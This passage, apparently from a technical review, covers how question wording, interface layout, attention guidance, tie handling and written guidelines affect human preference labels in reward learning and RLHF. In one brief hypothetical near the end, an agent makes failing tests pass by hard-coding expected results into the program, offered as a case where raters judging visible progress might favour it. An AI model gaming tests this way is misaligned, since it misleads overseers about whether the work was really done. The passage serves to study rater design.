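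One of the losing candidates was closer to the definition of partial return: "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" If the task ends, the last state has no future value, so only the reward already collected counts. In the coin example, the better path is then segment B, which circles over the coin and scores −1, rather than segment A, which drives toward the goal and scores −3. "Better immediate outcomes" is less definite, because a rater could reasonably count being three moves closer to the destination as an immediate outcome and answer A.

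### Results in the delivery task

The first experiment used the delivery task, with nine raters per group. The researchers had wanted ten, but they could not find a tenth person for the decision-making group who passed the comprehension test before the pool of recruits might have changed. Each rater labeled 50 of the 500 pairs from the training experiment, so the noiseless accuracies from the two experiments are roughly comparable:

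| Target model | Control, rewording experiment | Reworded question | Control, training experiment | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 75.4% |

Asking about immediate outcomes raised accuracy for partial return by 10.4 points. That gain and the accompanying fall in cross-entropy loss were both statistically significant. Asking about decision-making had no measurable effect on regret. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the loss fell slightly, and neither change was significant. (In their summary of results, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mark the change in accuracy as a positive trend, but their percentages show a drop.)

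The two control groups, made up of different people, answered the same question about nearly the same pairs, and their accuracies differ by only 1.1 points for each model. This makes it less likely that the 10-point gain came only from who signed up. But the tests again treat labels from one rater as independent. If a rater's labels had a correlation of even 0.05, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level.

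If the gain is real, one sentence produced about half the improvement of a full lesson, which suggests that some of the lesson's effect came from the more explicit question the trained raters answered.

Two details make the partial return result less impressive. Asking about immediate outcomes reduced raters' reliance on the future, but they, like raters in the other groups, still tended to favor the path that left the van better placed. The decision-making group's labels also fitted partial return better than the control group's did, and almost as well as the immediate-outcomes group's. Perhaps any question more specific than "Which path do you prefer?" makes people pay closer attention to what happened in the clip.

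Rewording the question failed to increase conformance with regret, possibly because raters have to know the best route to judge by regret, and they can't learn it from the wording of a question. Judging by partial return only requires them to ignore something they can see. In the delivery task, accuracy for regret did rise when raters saw the figures or learned to calculate them.

### Adding random tunnels

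Regret and change in expected return can differ only when chance is involved, so the second experiment added tunnels to the map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering is the best move when the van is far from its destination, because it may come out much closer, but it is a mistake when the van is already near.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two models with a map on which one tunnel exit has a sheep on it. Suppose that the van is 3 moves from the destination, where the best it can expect is 47. Driving one cell closer has a regret of 0 and a change in expected return of 0. Entering the tunnel costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a cell next to the destination, worth 49, or to the sheep, worth −50. The expected total is

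$$-1 + 0.5 \times 49 + 0.5 \times (-50) = -1.5$$

so entering has a regret of 47 − (−1.5) = 48.5. If the van is lucky and comes out next to the destination, its change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 47 = +1. A rater who judges by change in expected return will pick the lucky van 73 percent of the time, and one who judges by regret will practically never pick it.

Ten raters answered the control question, ten answered the decision-making question, and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither reworded question had its intended effect, and the differences from the control group were not significant. Accuracy for change in expected return was 67.8 percent in the control group and 69.4 percent in the "start with" group. Accuracy for regret was 65.9 percent in the control group and 61.2 percent in the decision-making group.

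The "start with" question made labels fit the regret model significantly better than the control group's did, although it was written for a different model. Its labels fit regret even better than those from the question written for regret. The researchers had not predicted this, and they give the p-value as below 0.05 in one place and below 0.01 in another, so the result needs repeating.

This may have happened because "to start with" made raters imagine choosing a route before the journey began. Someone in that position doesn't know where the tunnel will lead and has to judge whether entering is a good bet, which is what regret measures. The researchers meant the phrase to draw attention to where the van would be at the end of the path, ready to continue. Both readings are natural, and raters had no on-screen guidance about which one to use.

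The two models make different predictions only when at least one path enters a tunnel. If the second experiment generated its paths from random moves, as the first did, the models probably made the same predictions for many pairs. A better test would use pairs in which a bad gamble pays off or a good one fails.

### Better rewards from labels that fit no better

Only one of the four intended shifts in conformance was significant, but the learned rewards improved in three of the four comparisons. In the delivery task, labels from both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control labels did. With tunnels, the "start with" labels also improved the rewards when the learner assumed change in expected return. The decision-making labels did better than the control labels with larger training sets, but the same or worse with smaller ones.

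As with regret training in the space task, raters' mistakes may have moved to pairs where they matter less. Suppose two raters each label ten pairs, five with a difference of 1 point and five with a difference of 10. The first makes one mistake, on a 10-point pair, and the second makes three, all on 1-point pairs. The first rater is more accurate, at 90 percent against 70 percent, but has a higher average loss, at 1.16 against 0.46, and could mislead a learner more. There is a hint of this pattern in the regret results, where accuracy fell and the loss fell slightly in both experiments, but none of these changes was significant.

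The direction of the mistakes matters too. Random errors average out, but errors that all favor paths with coins do not, so two equally accurate sets of labels can lead to very different rewards.

The measure of success could also make a slight improvement in many learned rewards look like a large gain, because a policy with a normalized return of 0.91 counts as near-optimal and one with 0.89 does not.

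Chance is a strong candidate explanation, because each curve was based on only nine or ten people and the researchers again judged the curves by eye. The training experiment had already shown that these curves depend on more than conformance.

The first experiment kept the paired design of the training experiment, so researchers could directly test the effect of rewording the question. Within any of the nine sets of pairs, they could swap the control rater's labels with those of the rater who answered the reworded question. They could then learn rewards from each of the 512 possible arrangements. If few arrangements produced a gap between the two groups as large as the real one, the reworded question probably caused the gap.

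### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Yes-or-no labels provide stronger evidence that a question can change a trained model. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied rules that depend entirely on visible features. One was a fictional apartment building's pet code, which excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The others were a dress code, a school meal policy and the guidelines of an online forum.

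In the factual version of the task, raters saw a photo of a dog and said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the code. The researchers applied it afterward, counting a violation if the rater had answered yes to any feature. In the normative version, raters read the code, said whether the dog violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers used 2,000 images or comments for each rule and collected 20 judgments per item in each version.

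The factual version produced more violations under all four rules, though the two versions should have produced the same labels if people judged violations by checking for the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. For the meal rule, 37.8 percent of the images got significantly different labels in the two versions, and among images that raters disagreed about, the figure was 63 percent.

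Some of the gap could come from errors accumulating across questions. If a rater has a 10 percent chance of wrongly answering yes to each of three questions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because raters in the factual version were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

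Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether a lack of context explained the factual raters' labels. They told a third group what the judgment was about, for example whether the dogs would be out of place in small indoor spaces, but did not show them the rule. This group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" would accuse someone of breaking a rule. A threshold can describe this. A rater who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should answer yes when

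$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false yes}}}{c_{\text{false yes}} + c_{\text{false no}}}$$

where $p$ is the rater's probability that the answer is yes and each $c$ is the cost of one kind of mistake. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, it is 0.67. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as large would then answer yes to "Is it large?" and no to "Does it break the rule against large dogs?" The rater's belief about the dog is the same in both cases, but the cost of a wrong answer is not.

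The difference carried over to image and text classifiers. When the researchers tested them against people's normative judgments, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on normative labels and reported too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent.

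These tests used normative labels as the right answers, so they measure the error that comes from asking one question and using the answers for another purpose. They do not show that normative judgments are better. For a team that wanted to count large dogs, the normative labels would be the wrong ones. Wording was also not the only difference between the two groups, since only one of them read the rule. The researchers picked items for which at least one feature was arguable, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

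### Paraphrases and different questions

Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference when they asked some normative raters whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference either. With opinion questions, however, wording can change people's answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. A written rule may protect against this by giving raters something fixed to check.

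*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct chose which of two countries it preferred. The test covered 105 pairs of countries, six traits and five contexts, such as writing a news article or a school essay. The researchers asked each question 20 times, which gave 63,000 answers for each wording. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the choices far less than changing the context did. This result is useful for projects that use models as raters, but people may respond differently.

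Raters' answers can also change when the wording stays the same. Kern and colleagues asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, giving everyone the same definitions. Raters labeled 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech when both categories appeared on one screen, and 33.5 percent when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and for offensive language afterward. Classifiers trained on the different sets of labels also made different predictions. An experiment on wording therefore has to keep the layout and order of the questions constant.

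People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared two chatbot answers and picked the one they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent if they had called it "slightly better". So a rater who changes their answer after a question is reworded might have changed it anyway. A study that asks the same people twice needs a comparison group that sees the original question both times.

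### What a question leaves open

Researchers can reword a question to ask for a different kind of judgment, but raters still decide what its words mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the question will not reveal the problem, because each rater can be consistent about a different quality. A learner that treats their answers as one preference will interpret their different readings of the word as different values.

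Some projects try to prevent this by defining the term more narrowly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tells raters to judge helpfulness without considering safety, so a complete answer to a dangerous request should still get a high score. This makes the intended meaning clearer, but raters may find it hard to set their disapproval aside.

Other questions ask raters to predict what other people would prefer. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) describes a project to estimate what future users would like, which asked raters how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A rater who likes answer A but expects most people to like B should favor B. These labels suit that purpose, but a learner that treated them as evidence of the rater's own reward function would get this rater's preference wrong, even if the rater's forecast was perfect.

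Anyone who reuses a dataset therefore needs to know the exact question its raters were asked. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish their labeling prompts. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a form of survey design. They examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for outsiders to evaluate whose preferences the systems reflect.

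A team could also test its questions before using them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $3.75 per session and recruited about 20 people to get nine usable raters, so trying one more wording on the delivery task would cost about $75. Testing all six shortlisted questions would cost about $450 and give better evidence than a vote among researchers. The winning question would still need another trial in the task where the team planned to use it. When raters were asked about decision-making, accuracy for regret was about 1 point below the control group's in the delivery task, and nearly 5 points below after the researchers added tunnels to the same kind of map.

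## Directing raters' attention through the interface

When the question is general, raters decide for themselves which parts of a behavior matter. The team can instead use the interface to specify what to judge, and build the same instruction into the learner's preference model. Most of the interventions so far moved raters toward a rule already built into the model, whereas this one changes the model as well.

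*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm that has already learned from demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. They may keep a coffee cup upright and clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot works out which aspects of the task the demonstrations left unclear, asks a rater to compare movements that differ in them, and tells the rater to focus on those aspects.

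### A weight for attention to each feature

As in the delivery task, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a movement's distance from a person. Write $\phi_l$ for the total of feature $l$ over a movement and $w_l$ for how much the rater values it. Merker and colleagues add an attention weight $\beta_l$ for each feature, which can change from one comparison to the next:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, [\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]\big)}$$

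If every attention weight $\beta_l$ is the same, this is the ordinary partial return model. If $\beta_l$ is zero, the rater chooses as if feature $l$ did not exist. When the screen names a feature, the learner sets the weights of all the others to zero.

Suppose a rater's weights are 0.5 for distance from a person and 0.8 for distance from a laptop. Movement A is better by one unit on the first feature, and movement B is better by one unit on the second. Without guidance, the rater gives B an advantage of 0.3 and picks it with probability 0.57. If the same rater, with the same weights, considers only the person, A has an advantage of 0.5 and the rater picks it with probability 0.62.

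A learner that doesn't account for the instruction will misinterpret the guided answers. It will estimate that the weight on distance from the person is 0.5 higher than the weight on distance from the laptop. If the laptop's weight is already known to be 0.8, it will estimate the person's weight at 1.3.

The opposite mistake can be worse. Suppose the learner assumes that the rater considered only the person, but the rater weighed both features. The rater then picks A only 43 percent of the time, and the learner infers a weight of −0.3, as if the rater wanted the robot to move closer to the person. Even if the rater partly follows the instruction, the estimate is negative whenever the laptop gets more than five-eighths of the attention that the person gets.

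In an earlier experiment by the same group, the learner's assumption determined whether people's demonstrations improved the learned reward. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people physically guided a robot arm after it had named the feature it needed help with. Their demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 when the learner used attention weights, but lowered it by 0.017 when the learner ignored which feature the robot had named. On this scale, 1 is the full range among the test movements.

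That experiment is weaker evidence that the instruction itself made a difference. The same people also gave demonstrations without an instruction, and when the learner applied attention weights to those too, the differences were no longer significant. People did seem to follow the instruction, since they mostly reported emphasizing the named feature and became less consistent about the other features.

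### Finding what the demonstrations left unclear

The robot finds unclear features by measuring how much they vary across demonstrations. Someone who is careful about the distance from a laptop will keep it similar in every demonstration. If the distance varies widely, the person either doesn't care about it or wasn't attending to it. The robot compares this variation with the variation from simulated demonstrators, both those who attended to the feature and those who didn't. A language model separately screens out features that are probably irrelevant to the task, such as the distance from an apple.

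Merker and colleagues use the result to edit the learner's prior, which is its belief about the weights before any comparisons. They keep what the learner inferred from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, erase what it inferred about the unclear ones, and hold the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the unclear features, so a standard method for choosing informative comparisons will concentrate on them. Without this edit, the robot would use its first questions to correct false beliefs.

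The researchers tested this "informed prior" in 20 configurations of two simulated scenes, with one or two unclear features. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 movements it ranked highest. The informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0 percent after five comparisons and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four comparisons in one configuration. Mistakes in the diagnosis reduced the benefit because the learner then erased something it had learned correctly from the demonstrations.

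Telling the simulated rater where to focus added much less. With two unclear features, the instruction made little difference to the informed prior's results. With one unclear feature, the score peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. Adding the instruction to the standard method made that method's score level off below the result without an instruction.

The problem was that guided answers taught the learner nothing about trade-offs. A rater who considers only the person never reveals how much extra distance from the laptop would make up for passing closer to the person. The learner also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If its estimated weight for the person rises to 0.8, its estimated weight for the laptop can be no higher than 0.6, and the robot will pass too close to the laptop.

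In principle, guided answers could still reveal the size of a rater's weight, because a rater with a weight of 0.5 chooses A 62 percent of the time. But this works only if the learner has an accurate estimate of how consistently the rater answers. A rater who concentrates on a single feature may answer more consistently than usual, and the learner would then overestimate the weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the unclear features become clearer, but they have not yet tested this.

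### Twelve people and ten comparisons per task

In the user study, twelve people each worked under all four conditions of a 2 by 2 design, using the informed prior and the standard one, with and without an instruction. Each condition had two tasks, and in each task they compared ten pairs of simulated movements. The unclear feature was the distance from the laptop in one task and the distance from the person in the other. The instruction named the feature and added, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

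Both the prior and the instruction significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). They helped about equally when used alone, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The instruction lowered raters' average workload from 24.7 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the prior made no difference to workload. Raters also found guided comparisons easier and understood their purpose better.

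The instruction may have helped real people more than simulated ones because real people may overlook a feature unless someone points it out. Unguided simulated raters considered every feature equally, so an instruction could only remove information. The study also ended after ten comparisons, so it could not show whether guidance would do harm later.

The conditions favored the method in some ways. The researchers gave the system the correct list of unclear features and told raters the task's four goals, so raters didn't have to rely on their own values. The learner's attention weights also changed along with the instruction, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the raters. Refitting the learner to the guided answers without the attention weights would help separate the two effects without requiring new raters.

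Some raters felt constrained by the instruction. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally. These raters had noticed that the robot was not asking them about the balance between goals, a gap that also appeared in the simulations. The group as a whole showed no significant preference for having an instruction.

### Choosing comparisons that people can answer

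Focusing on the right feature doesn't help a rater if the two movements look the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. Splitting that range in half means asking whether the rater prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which nobody can answer reliably. The paper also proves that under a popular method for choosing questions, a pair of identical movements scores as high as any other question.

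Their alternative chooses the comparison with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the rater will answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the rater's weights. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the rater can give confidently.

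Suppose half of the weights that the robot considers possible give A a reward 2 higher than B, and the other half give B a reward 2 higher than A. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which half is right. A rater with either set of weights picks the better movement 88 percent of the time, so the answer leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty and the robot gains 0.47 bits. If the differences were 0.2 instead of 2, the robot would gain 0.007 bits, less than a sixtieth as much.

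Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. In all three tasks, people found the questions chosen for information gain easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions. *CLARIFY* (2025) applies a related idea to a simulated walking robot and reports that people labeled its clearer pairs more accurately.

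A reward learner can also learn trade-offs from easy comparisons. In the example with the person and the laptop, suppose A is better by ten units on the first feature and B is better by ten units on the second. B's advantage then rises from 0.3 to 3, and an unguided rater picks B 95 percent of the time. This works only if the movements differ by that much and the rater notices both features.

A team that wants to isolate one feature can choose pairs that differ mainly in that feature. Bıyık and colleagues encourage this with an extra term in their formula. Such pairs would also protect Merker and colleagues' learner from raters who ignore the instruction, because the other features would hardly affect the choice. Merker and colleagues' selection rule ignores the other features once the instruction is on the screen, so the movements may differ in them by any amount.

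Asking easy questions doesn't correct a wrong choice rule, however. In the coin example, a learner that assumes partial return and one that assumes regret would both predict that raters find the comparison fairly easy, but they would predict opposite answers.

### Letting raters say that they can't tell

Some close comparisons will remain, and an "about equal" button lets raters avoid guessing. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a minimum noticeable difference, $\delta$. If A's reward is higher than B's by $d$, then

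$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - d}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + d}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

When $\delta$ is zero, nobody answers "equal" and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve. With $\delta = 1$ and $d = 2$, the rater picks A 73 percent of the time, "equal" 22 percent and B 5 percent. Without the "equal" button, the rater would wrongly pick B 12 percent of the time. The button also reduced wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older statistical models that also assign some probability to ties.

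A learner without such a model has to do something else with the ties. Christiano and colleagues counted each one as half a choice for either side, and other projects discard them. If raters follow the formula with $\delta = 1$, both approaches misestimate the difference in reward:

| True difference | Share of "equal" answers | Estimate if ties are discarded | Estimate if ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|
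| 1 | 38% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2% | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Discarding ties exaggerates small differences proportionally more than large ones, which can distort trade-offs between features. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also finds that ignoring ties biases the estimated strength of preferences, but it lacked human-labeled data with ties to test its correction.

Ties are common enough to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. For the typical pair of models, 11.4 percent of votes were ties, and ties were more frequent between models closer in quality.

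Other interfaces have raters report how strong their preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that raters often changed "slightly better" answers three days later, so it tested its models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the test less noisy, but a learner trained only on strong preferences would learn little about close comparisons.

### What raters read in long answers

A chatbot's answer has no short list of features to name, and raters may not read all of it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts. In 54 percent of comparisons, they went back to a section they had already read, most often in the answer they went on to choose.

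Skipped text has an attention weight of zero, but an ordinary learner assumes that the rater read everything. If raters regularly miss mistakes near the end of an answer, the learner will infer that raters don't care about such mistakes.

The DxHF interface tries to make long answers easier to compare. As Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, describe it, a language model splits both answers into short claims. The interface fades the claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. (This differs from a rubric, which splits the judgment into criteria.)

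In a test with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy from 61.6 to 66.3 percent and added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out answers given with complete certainty. But the test used only ten conversations, and "accuracy" meant agreement with the preferences recorded in an existing dataset, so people who sincerely disagreed with the earlier raters were counted as wrong.

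Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model used to pick out the relevant claims could introduce its own bias. They also consider the interface unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, because raters may lose their impression of the whole text. The interface raises the attention weight of individual facts and probably lowers that of tone. The researchers did not train a reward model on the labels, so the effect on the learned reward is unknown.

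*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened after training. Its interface shows a map of the robot's behaviors and lets the rater compare whole groups of clips, so that one judgment produces several labels. Ten experts taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs.

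| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward after training | 648 | 1,043 |

The experts also produced 86.7 percent more labels with groups, but found the interface more mentally demanding. Seven of the ten got a better policy with groups, though the difference in average reward was not statistically significant. In simulations, exploring and comparing groups led to significantly better policies than comparing pairs. When both methods had the same number of labels, the advantage shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.08), so much of the benefit probably came from collecting more labels in the same time.

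### Screen layout

Layout can change labels even when nobody intends to direct attention. Kern and colleagues compared five arrangements of the same two categories, hate speech and offensive language. Raters marked 51.6 percent of tweets as offensive when both categories appeared on one screen, and 59.0 percent when they judged every tweet for offensive language before starting on hate speech.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, the one-screen labels produced the least accurate classifier, at 77.2 percent versus 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. These figures average the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on inoffensive tweets. For hate speech, the one-screen labels did not produce the least accurate classifier. The one-screen layout needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues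 suspect that it is the most common in practice.

Task design also affects the labels that language models give when they are used as raters. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labeled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The share of tweets that a model put in each category typically varied by 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points across designs, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points for people across Kern and colleagues' five layouts. Showing the models six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share marked as offensive by 5.9 points on average. Most models gave nearly the same labels when the researchers repeated a design, so a team that tested only one layout could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

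## How language-model developers instruct and train raters

Language-model developers steer raters mainly through written guidelines, and use tests and supervision to check that raters follow them. The main problem is getting many raters to agree on what makes one answer better than another. Developers rarely have to choose between partial return and regret.

### One score shared by every rater

The usual preference model for chatbots is the logistic curve with a single score, $r(x,y)$, for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The learner assumes that every rater uses the same function $r$.

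Partial return and regret predict the same choices when a whole answer counts as one step and nothing follows it. The two answers being compared respond to the same prompt, so the score of the best possible answer appears in both regrets and cancels out.

The difference between judging by progress so far and judging by regret may reappear when language models work as agents over many steps. Suppose raters compare two unfinished attempts to repair a program that fails ten tests. One agent has made three tests pass by writing the expected results into the code. The other has found the fault but hasn't changed anything yet. A rater who counts only the tests passed so far will pick the first agent, while one who judges by regret will probably pick the second. Developers would have to specify in their guidelines for such tasks which kind of judgment they want.

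Single answers are difficult to compare because $r$ combines several qualities. Suppose answer A is 2 points more helpful than answer B, and B is 2 points more truthful. A rater who gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and truthfulness a weight of 0.5 scores A higher by 1 and picks it 73 percent of the time. A rater with the weights swapped picks A 27 percent of the time. If raters are split evenly between these two weightings, they pick A 50 percent of the time overall, and the learner assigns the answers equal rewards even though every rater thinks one is better.

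Guidelines can prevent this by listing the qualities that count and ranking them. The learned score then partly reflects the views of whoever wrote the guidelines.

### From a hundred examples to close supervision

Early projects gave raters fairly little guidance. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, hired raters through the data company Scale AI. The researchers explained the task with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had labeled themselves. Raters then compared four pieces of text at a time.

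The researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. They agreed with Scale's raters 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries. Random choices among four options would agree 25 percent of the time. If 0 means the agreement expected from guessing and 1 means perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement was about 0.47 with one another, and 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries with the raters.

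This gap also affected how the researchers could test the finished model. If the same raters provide the training labels and judge the result, a good outcome shows that the model learned to please those raters, but not that they were judging what the researchers cared about. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

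Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to write summaries in 2020, responded by working much more closely with their raters. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they also made their own judgment the standard, defining the task as producing short summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

OpenAI used a similar approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening test, an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a shared chat room where researchers answered raters' questions. According to Coyne, the screening measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded.

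The researchers asked raters for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but these qualities can conflict. When raters labeled the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". In the example above, this would be like training the learner on labels that favor A and then testing it with raters who favor B. The change may have been sensible, but the training and evaluation labels measure different scores, so it would be a mistake to pool them.

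Ouyang and colleagues' training raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening therefore did not produce unusually high agreement, although it had other purposes, such as finding people who could recognize harmful text.

An agreement rate of 73 percent may seem low for raters who share a score, but the logistic rule predicts some disagreement even then. If two raters both pick the better answer with probability $p$, they agree with probability

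$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.84$, the agreement rate is 73 percent. Raters with identical scores would therefore agree about as often as OpenAI's did if the answers in every pair differed by about 1.6 points. But raters who answered consistently and had different scores could also agree at this rate.

A project could distinguish these cases by asking raters to judge some pairs twice. Under the logistic rule with one shared score, raters should agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with one another's. If they agree with their own much more often, they probably weigh the qualities differently from one another, and clearer guidelines might help. The second judgment should come long enough after the first that raters don't remember their answers.

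### Broad words and separate rules

Anthropic took a looser approach in 2022. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. They banned only a few, whose work was very poor. Coyne quotes their hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

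Even this project had a chat channel where raters and researchers discussed hard cases. Coyne argues that the channel made the raters' judgments less independent, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

For its 2022 chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind divided good behavior into separate rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters whether an answer broke a given rule.

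These approaches could produce different labels for the same pair of answers. Suppose a user asks which shares to buy, and one answer names three companies while the other explains how to spread risk. Anthropic's raters would decide for themselves which answer was more helpful and whether naming companies was harmful. OpenAI's training raters would probably favor the direct answer because they prioritized helpfulness. Sparrow's raters would only have to decide whether naming companies counts as financial advice.

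Separate rules make the rater's job simpler, but the developer still has to decide how heavily to weigh a broken rule against an unhelpful answer. When the instructions use broad words, raters have to make that decision themselves. A rater may not know whether the developer wants a personal opinion, an estimate of what the public thinks or a guess at company policy. Coyne finds this problem in OpenAI's instructions as well, and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

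### Writing guidelines and choosing raters

Two papers document current practice in some detail. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta collected judgments of whether chatbot answers seem natural to native speakers of 47 language varieties. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how six Polish institutions built a family of Polish language models.

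Whitehouse and colleagues first tried out their guidelines in five languages they spoke. They struggled to agree on whether an answer had the right local tone, and raters can't be expected to follow a standard that its designers apply inconsistently. The researchers rewrote the prompts and made the guidelines more concrete. For example, they specified that a helpful tone requires both an attempt to help and some emotional engagement. Agreement was higher in the full project.

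Kocoń and colleagues chose outside raters through a practical test. Applicants scored answers from 1 to 5, explained their low scores, corrected bad answers and wrote better ones. The team judged the 70 applications on agreement with gold labels, clarity of explanations and knowledge of the subject. About 40 percent of all raters came from inside the project.

Whitehouse and colleagues also had to check language skills. Each applicant for an expert role had a 30-minute interview with a subject expert. Other raters came through an outside company and had to pass its fluency certification.

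### Practice, calibration and gold labels

After selection, the Polish raters judged 100 practice samples with gold labels. Each received an individual report, and the group met to discuss mistakes and unusual cases. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue, though the description of the process doesn't include the threshold.

At Meta, expert raters read the guidelines in advance and attended live training sessions, which they could rewatch. They then took a practice test for each quality, with gold labels from the researchers. Anyone who scored below the 80 percent pass mark received more training. Raters from the outside company took the same tests after passing quizzes on the guidelines.

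A pass mark is a more reliable filter when the test is longer. A rater who matches the gold label 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 questions right. If raters who fail can retake a test of the same length after retraining, that rater's overall chance of passing rises to 62 percent, even if the retraining has no effect. On a 100-question test, the chance of getting at least 80 right on the first try is only about 2 percent.

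A test that uses close comparisons can also fail many raters who fit the preference model perfectly. If the designers score the better answer only 1 point higher, a rater who shares their scores and follows the model will pick it 73 percent of the time. Gold labels work best on pairs with a clear difference, but a test made of such pairs reveals little about how raters will choose when qualities conflict and neither answer is clearly better.

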